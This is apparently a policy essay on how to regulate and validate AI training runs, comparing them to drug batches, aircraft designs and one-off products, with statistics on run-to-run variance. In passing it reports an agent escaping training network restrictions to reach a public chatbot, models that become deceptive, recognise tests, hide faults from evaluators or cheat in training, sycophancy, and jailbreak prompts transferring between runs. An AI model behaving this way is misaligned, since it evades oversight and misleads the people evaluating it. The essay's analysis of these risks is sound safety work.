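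Feakins and colleagues' definition concerns deployment, whereas OpenAI's proposal applies while the developer is still making the model. Training can itself be dangerous because an agent learns by taking actions. A badly mixed batch of tablets can't hurt a patient while it is in the blender, but the agent that reached a public chatbot on 20 September did so months before anyone could have released it, so no release test could have prevented the incident.

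A safety case for continuing a run might therefore have to support two claims. The first is that the model can't do serious harm during training. Engineers can test much of this directly by attacking their own network restrictions and timing how quickly they notice a breach and stop the run. In the September incident, the alarm took 15 minutes and stopping the run took about two and a half hours. The alarm was reasonably fast, but software can do a great deal in two and a half hours, so a reviewer might ask for a system that stops the run automatically.

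The second claim is that the finished model will be safe enough to use. The evidence for this is weaker, because the developer has no record of earlier runs with the same recipe. It can use results from smaller models and test checkpoints during training, stopping the run if a result crosses a set limit. Regular testing might show a model becoming more deceptive long before it fails a release test, much as a control chart shows a drift while every tablet still passes. But the checkpoints all come from one run, so they can't show how a second run would turn out. If the model learns to recognise the tests, the checkpoints will also look better than they are.

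Writing out a safety case can expose a gap that good scores don't reveal. If someone at OpenAI had had to justify the claim that the GPT-4o update was not sycophantic, they would have found that the release process had no test for sycophancy. But a safety case can be convincing and still wrong if it rests on a false assumption, as Boeing's assessment of MCAS did.

Much would therefore depend on who has to accept the case. OpenAI itself had set the new requirements when it restarted its large reinforcement learning run in August. An outside reviewer would be more independent, but would need access to confidential training data and test results, enough expertise to question them, and the authority to leave thousands of expensive GPUs idle during the review.

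## Batch, design or one-off: four ways to classify a training run

A reviewer assessing a safety case must decide which earlier evidence counts. A drug manufacturer can point to previous batches, and Boeing can point to an approved design. An AI developer could try either, depending on what the reviewer considers the product to be. People who want to regulate AI like drugs have run into the same difficulty.

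### What an "FDA for AI" would approve

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines approval regulation, in which a company has to test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They argue that this works for drugs partly because everyone can identify what is under review, which is the molecule even more than the company that makes it. If thousands of patients take the same molecule, the regulator can pool their experiences and estimate how often it damages the liver.

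With AI, it is harder to know which results belong together. A customer can fine-tune a model or build it into software that gives it new tools, and either step may change how dangerous it is. Carpenter and Ezell also note that a regulator might not count a new model as new if its structure and training data closely match those of an existing one. That would be risky, because two runs of one recipe can fail very differently. Chang and colleagues cite a case in which even branches of a single pretraining run, differing only in the last 1% of their text, refused differently after identical post-training.

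*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the policy research group AI Now Institute, concludes that FDA-style review fits best where someone applies a model to a definite task, because a reviewer can then check whether the product is safe and does its job. The institute thinks the problems may be intractable for the general model underneath, since nobody can list all the possible harms in advance. It would still make developers document those models and their training data, so that reviewers could assess the products built on them.

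Regulators could also copy the FAA and require developers to get permission before any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to check each one. The developer could release the model once it met them all. This would treat every model above the threshold as a new type of aircraft. The threshold would determine which runs need a certificate, but not whether a fine-tuned copy needs another one.

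*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* rejects the whole approach. It responds to Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, who said the administration was considering a requirement that advanced models be "proven safe" before release. The article argues that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop and register, while many AI models come and go in 10 to 15 months, and that a pill has a specific use while a model has countless uses. Its main objection is that delay does harm. Models' short lives are a good argument against slow approval of each one. But they also make evidence about the process more valuable, because if a developer makes several models in much the same way, that evidence could outlast any one of them.

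These arguments mostly concern the AI counterpart of clinical approval, the decision about whether a product is safe and useful enough to sell. Carpenter and Ezell mention factory inspections and manufacturing data only in passing. Manufacturing control is about whether the next batch will match the one that patients took in the trial. A matching hash shows that a copy of a model is identical to the original, but it is much harder to tell whether a second training run will match the first. There are at least four ways to classify that second run.

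| A training run as | What the developer validates | What evaluators test | What counts as a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A batch | The recipe, by repeating it | Each new model, against fixed limits | A different value for any essential variable |
| Design work | The finished weights, as a design | One set of weights at length, and copies by their hash | Any alteration to the weights |
| A single-patient batch | The post-training, on several base models | Each new model, with limits that allow for differences between base models | New post-training, or a base model outside the accepted range |
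| A one-off | The code, equipment and safeguards, piece by piece | The finished model, as thoroughly as possible | Every departure from the plan, judged as it happens |

### A run as a batch

If a run is a batch, the developer repeats the recipe until it knows the average result and the spread, and then tests each new model against limits set in advance. Some evidence supports treating runs this way. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of jailbreak prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on models from other runs of the same recipe. Those models failed on the prompts about 93% as often as the first model did, so a developer can expect an attack that works very well on one run's model to work on the next.

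The finer details are less consistent between runs. When one type of attack beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed in about 25% of comparisons with a model from another run of the recipe, but in only 2% of comparisons with a model from the same run. A tablet maker can use the same tests on every batch because it knows how tablets go wrong, but a new model may have its own weak points.

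The larger obstacle is that frontier developers replace their recipes before using them a second time. The batch comparison therefore fits the models regulators most want to control less well than it fits small research models, which scientists train repeatedly with the same recipe.

### A run as design work

An aircraft maker spends years on a design and then builds hundreds of copies. If the finished weights are treated as the design, training corresponds to the design work and each copy on a server corresponds to an aircraft. Checking that each copy matches the design is then trivial, and evaluators can put all their effort into a single set of weights.

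This is probably the best basis for deciding whether a company may release a particular model, but it leaves little room for proof of the training procedure. The FAA doesn't approve a wing because the engineers followed the company's manual, and the established process for certifying the MAX didn't catch the flaw in MCAS. The regulator would also learn little about the next run from approving one model, because the next run would be a new design even if the recipe were the same.

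The comparison fails where engineers rely on calculation. They can calculate the stress on a wing from its drawings and then confirm the result with load tests. Nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its weights in this way, so any judgement about a model has to rely much more on tests. Customers also alter models far more freely than airlines alter aircraft.

### A run as a single-patient batch

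A cell therapy company can standardise how it processes a patient's cells even though it can't choose the cells. Similarly, a developer that has pretrained a base model can't afford to repeat the pretraining, but it could validate the post-training separately by applying it to several base models.

Chang and colleagues did this with 75 of them and found that the prompts a model failed on depended mostly on its base model. A developer with only two or three base models of different ages could also learn something this way, but couldn't tell whether a difference came from the recipe or from chance.

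Cell therapy companies also know roughly which starting cells are acceptable. Nobody has comparable limits for base models, so a developer wouldn't know which models to reject.

The exceptions for failed batches shouldn't carry over to training runs either. A doctor may use cells that missed a limit because the patient has consented and may have no better option. A model that misses a limit could affect millions of people who haven't consented, and the developer can usually keep selling the previous model.

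### A run as a one-off

If a run is a one-off, the developer doesn't claim that another run would turn out the same. The developer can follow FDA's 1987 advice for one-off products and collect far more data than usual. It can also validate the parts it reuses, such as its network restrictions and the software that stops a run. An engineer who lowers the learning rate halfway through would record the reason and the effect, because there is no validated range to stay within.

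Engineers can trust a one-off bridge because they know the strength of its steel and can calculate the load on every beam. AI developers have no comparable theory, so the case for a one-off model rests heavily on release tests, which are less informative if the model can distinguish them from ordinary use. Treating a run as a one-off, if taken literally, also wastes evidence from other runs. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals under every seed that Fraser and colleagues tried, and a developer should take that into account even though its own run is unique.

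It is most sensible to classify a frontier model as a mixture. The main pretraining run is a one-off, post-training can be validated somewhat like the process for a single-patient batch, and the copies of the model conform to a design. Treating the whole run as a batch would require repeated runs, which don't exist.

### What a number of good runs would show

How many repetitions would it take? If a share *p* of runs ends in an unacceptable model, *n* independent runs all turn out well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that still gives at least a 5% chance of such a clean record is

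1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For large *n* it is close to 3/*n*, so a bound one-tenth as large takes about ten times as many runs.

The formula assumes that the tests catch every bad model. If they catch a bad model only with probability *d*, a clean record limits the product *pd* instead of *p*, just as it did for the contaminated heparin. The bound on *p* is then the same figure divided by *d*, up to a maximum of 100%:

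| Runs without a detected failure | Tests catch every bad model | Tests catch half | Tests catch one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 52% | 100% |
| 59 | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 299 | 1% | 2% | 10% |

A frontier developer normally has one successful run, which rules out only a failure rate above 95%, and even that assumes perfect tests. Ten successful runs would be an unusually large experiment for a language model and would still be consistent with a recipe that fails a quarter of the time.

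The count also starts again when the recipe changes. One failure in 59 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 5% to about 8%, and the developer would then need 93 runs in total, with no other failures, to bring it back to 5%.

Developers could estimate *d* by deliberately training faulty models and counting how many the tests catch, much as sterilization engineers put resistant spores in a load. But this measures only how well the tests catch the faults they thought to plant.

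The table also assumes that the tests have an independent chance of catching each bad model. If a recipe always produces a bad model and the tests catch half of such models at random, the chance of 59 passes is less than one in 500 quadrillion. But if there is a 50% chance that the tests can't detect this kind of flaw at all, the chance of 59 passes is at least 50%. The tests catch half of the bad models on average in both cases, but repetition helps only in the first.

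### Miniature factories

Because large runs are so expensive, a developer might offer a record of small ones instead. The computation for pretraining is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so a model with a hundredth of the weights and a hundredth of the text takes about one ten-thousandth of the computation. All 59 small runs together would take about 0.6% as much computation as one large run.

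Makers of biological drugs, which come from living cells, already work this way. They may study a 10,000-litre process in a two-litre vessel, known as a scale-down model. Scientists try to match the conditions around the cells, such as oxygen and acidity, rather than shrink everything in proportion, because stirring that mixes a small vessel well may leave parts of a large tank short of oxygen. They also use small copies of the equipment for experiments they could never run in the factory, such as adding a known amount of virus to find out whether purification removes it.

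A company can rely on results from a scale-down model only if it shows that the model represents the full-size process. In its 2011 guidance, FDA tells companies to understand how the two differ, because the differences limit what the small experiments can support. The company compares cell growth, yield and drug quality at both sizes. The comparison is more convincing if the company sets the largest acceptable difference in advance and shows that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough, since a comparison with two or three full-size batches would often miss a real one.

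This comparison needs full-size batches, and an AI developer has only one full-size run. The developer can check whether its small runs correctly predicted that model's score, but not whether they correctly predicted the spread between large runs, because a single result has no spread. For that, it would have to rely on a general finding that variation shrinks, or at least stays the same, as models grow.

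### Does variation shrink as models grow?

There is a theoretical reason to expect some shrinkage. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) finds that the variance from random starting weights falls in inverse proportion to a network's width (the number of units in each layer). A network ten times as wide would have about a third of the standard deviation from this source. However, networks of different widths behaved less alike on harder tasks, such as language modelling, and later in training. A narrow network's results could therefore be a poor basis for predicting a wide one's, for reasons unrelated to chance.

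The scores of larger models are fairly steady on average. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-weight models that differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.2 points on a test with about 10,000 questions and about 2 points on a test with 100, where one changed answer moves the score by one point. Every run used the training text in the same order, so ordinary repetitions might vary more.

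*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares model sizes more directly, using reinforcement learning on programming problems with three seeds per setting. The scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1 point for models with 7 billion weights and 0.5 or less for models with 32 billion. But the larger models varied more in how they failed than in their scores. The rate at which their programs exceeded limits on computing resources had a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points.

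An average can also hide variation in the scores that make it up. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether some initial training on artificial text helps a model. Three models with 3 billion weights each had average scores within half a point of one another. On one grammar test, however, the initial training appeared to lower the score by 0.3 points with one seed and raise it by 0.9 with another.

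Training runs of moderately large models don't always go smoothly either. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in test accuracy across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights, even when the order of the text stayed the same. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), training broke down in one of three runs of a model that size, and the average for that setting covers only the other two. According to the paper's appendix, repeated runs are uncommon at this scale, and it cites comparisons of models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights that used one run per method.

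*PolyPythias* found two outliers among its 50 runs, both at the largest size, 410 million weights. If size made no difference, both would be at that size about 4% of the time. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they don't support the idea that large runs are less prone to accidents.

### Rare words and sudden abilities

Safety failures are often responses to unusual inputs, so average scores may be the wrong thing to compare. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes and compared the probabilities that the models gave to every possible next token. For two models with probabilities *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*), their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

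Σ *p*(*s*) log(*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)),

which is zero when the two models agree exactly. If one model gives two words chances of 90% and 10% while another gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37.

Models trained from different seeds first became more alike as they all learned which words are common. They then diverged as each began to use the surrounding text in its own way, even though every model was getting better at prediction. Later they slowly converged again, and larger models converged faster. The smallest models ended training about as different from one another as they had been at the start.

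This supports the idea that size reduces variation, at least up to 410 million weights. But although models trained from different seeds came to agree on common words, they ended up further apart on rare words than when they began. If dangerous requests behave like rare words, the average will overstate how similarly runs handle them. Fehlauer and colleagues didn't test refusals, so this is a guess. Chang and colleagues did test them, and found that the effect of the pretraining run did not reliably decline between 150 million and 1 billion weights.

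A more serious difficulty is that small models may all behave well because they can't do anything else. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest networks all failed. Somewhat larger ones split into two groups, those that learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that didn't. At the largest sizes, most seeds succeeded.

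Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in language models. To avoid the cost of full pretraining, they gave a finished model new random weights in its last layers, trained it further and repeated this 80 times. One group of models with 500 million weights scored near zero on a multiple-choice test because they hadn't learned the answer format, while the other group scored at least as well as guessing. The models with 1.5 billion weights all scored roughly as well as guessing or better.

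This variation would be a problem for a regulator if the ability in question were hiding a fault from an evaluator instead of addition. Fifty-nine small models might all pass because none has the ability, which gives an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate for models of that size. At a larger size, half of the runs might acquire it. Runs vary most around the size at which an ability first becomes learnable, and new abilities tend to appear in frontier models.

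### What small runs can still do

Developers already use small models to choose recipes. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two data recipes ranked in the same order on models with 60 million to 750 million weights as on models with about 1 billion. Agreement was high on some tests but not on others. The best predictor of agreement was a test's ratio of signal to noise, where the signal is the spread of scores across different models and the noise is how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training. Across the tests, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of pairs that ranked in the same order on the small and larger models.

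Their way of measuring noise may help a developer with only one large run use its checkpoints to identify unreliable tests. They trained 20 models with 1 billion weights each, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the text in the other ten. Tests whose scores varied most between these runs also tended to fluctuate most between the last checkpoints of a single run. But the tests covered knowledge, mathematics and programming rather than safety.

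Small runs are more useful for rejecting a recipe than for approving one. If three out of ten small models learn to cheat in training, the developer has good reason to change the recipe before paying for a large run, even though a larger model might have turned out differently. If none of the ten cheats, the recipe could still be flawed, because the small models may not have been capable of cheating.

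To justify more than that, developers would need to repeat runs at several sizes, predict the spread of results at the next size and publish the prediction before checking it. A series of correct predictions would be the closest equivalent to qualifying a scale-down model. There would still be a gap in size between the largest model that anyone can afford to train repeatedly and the model for release, and the evidence would be stronger if that gap were small.
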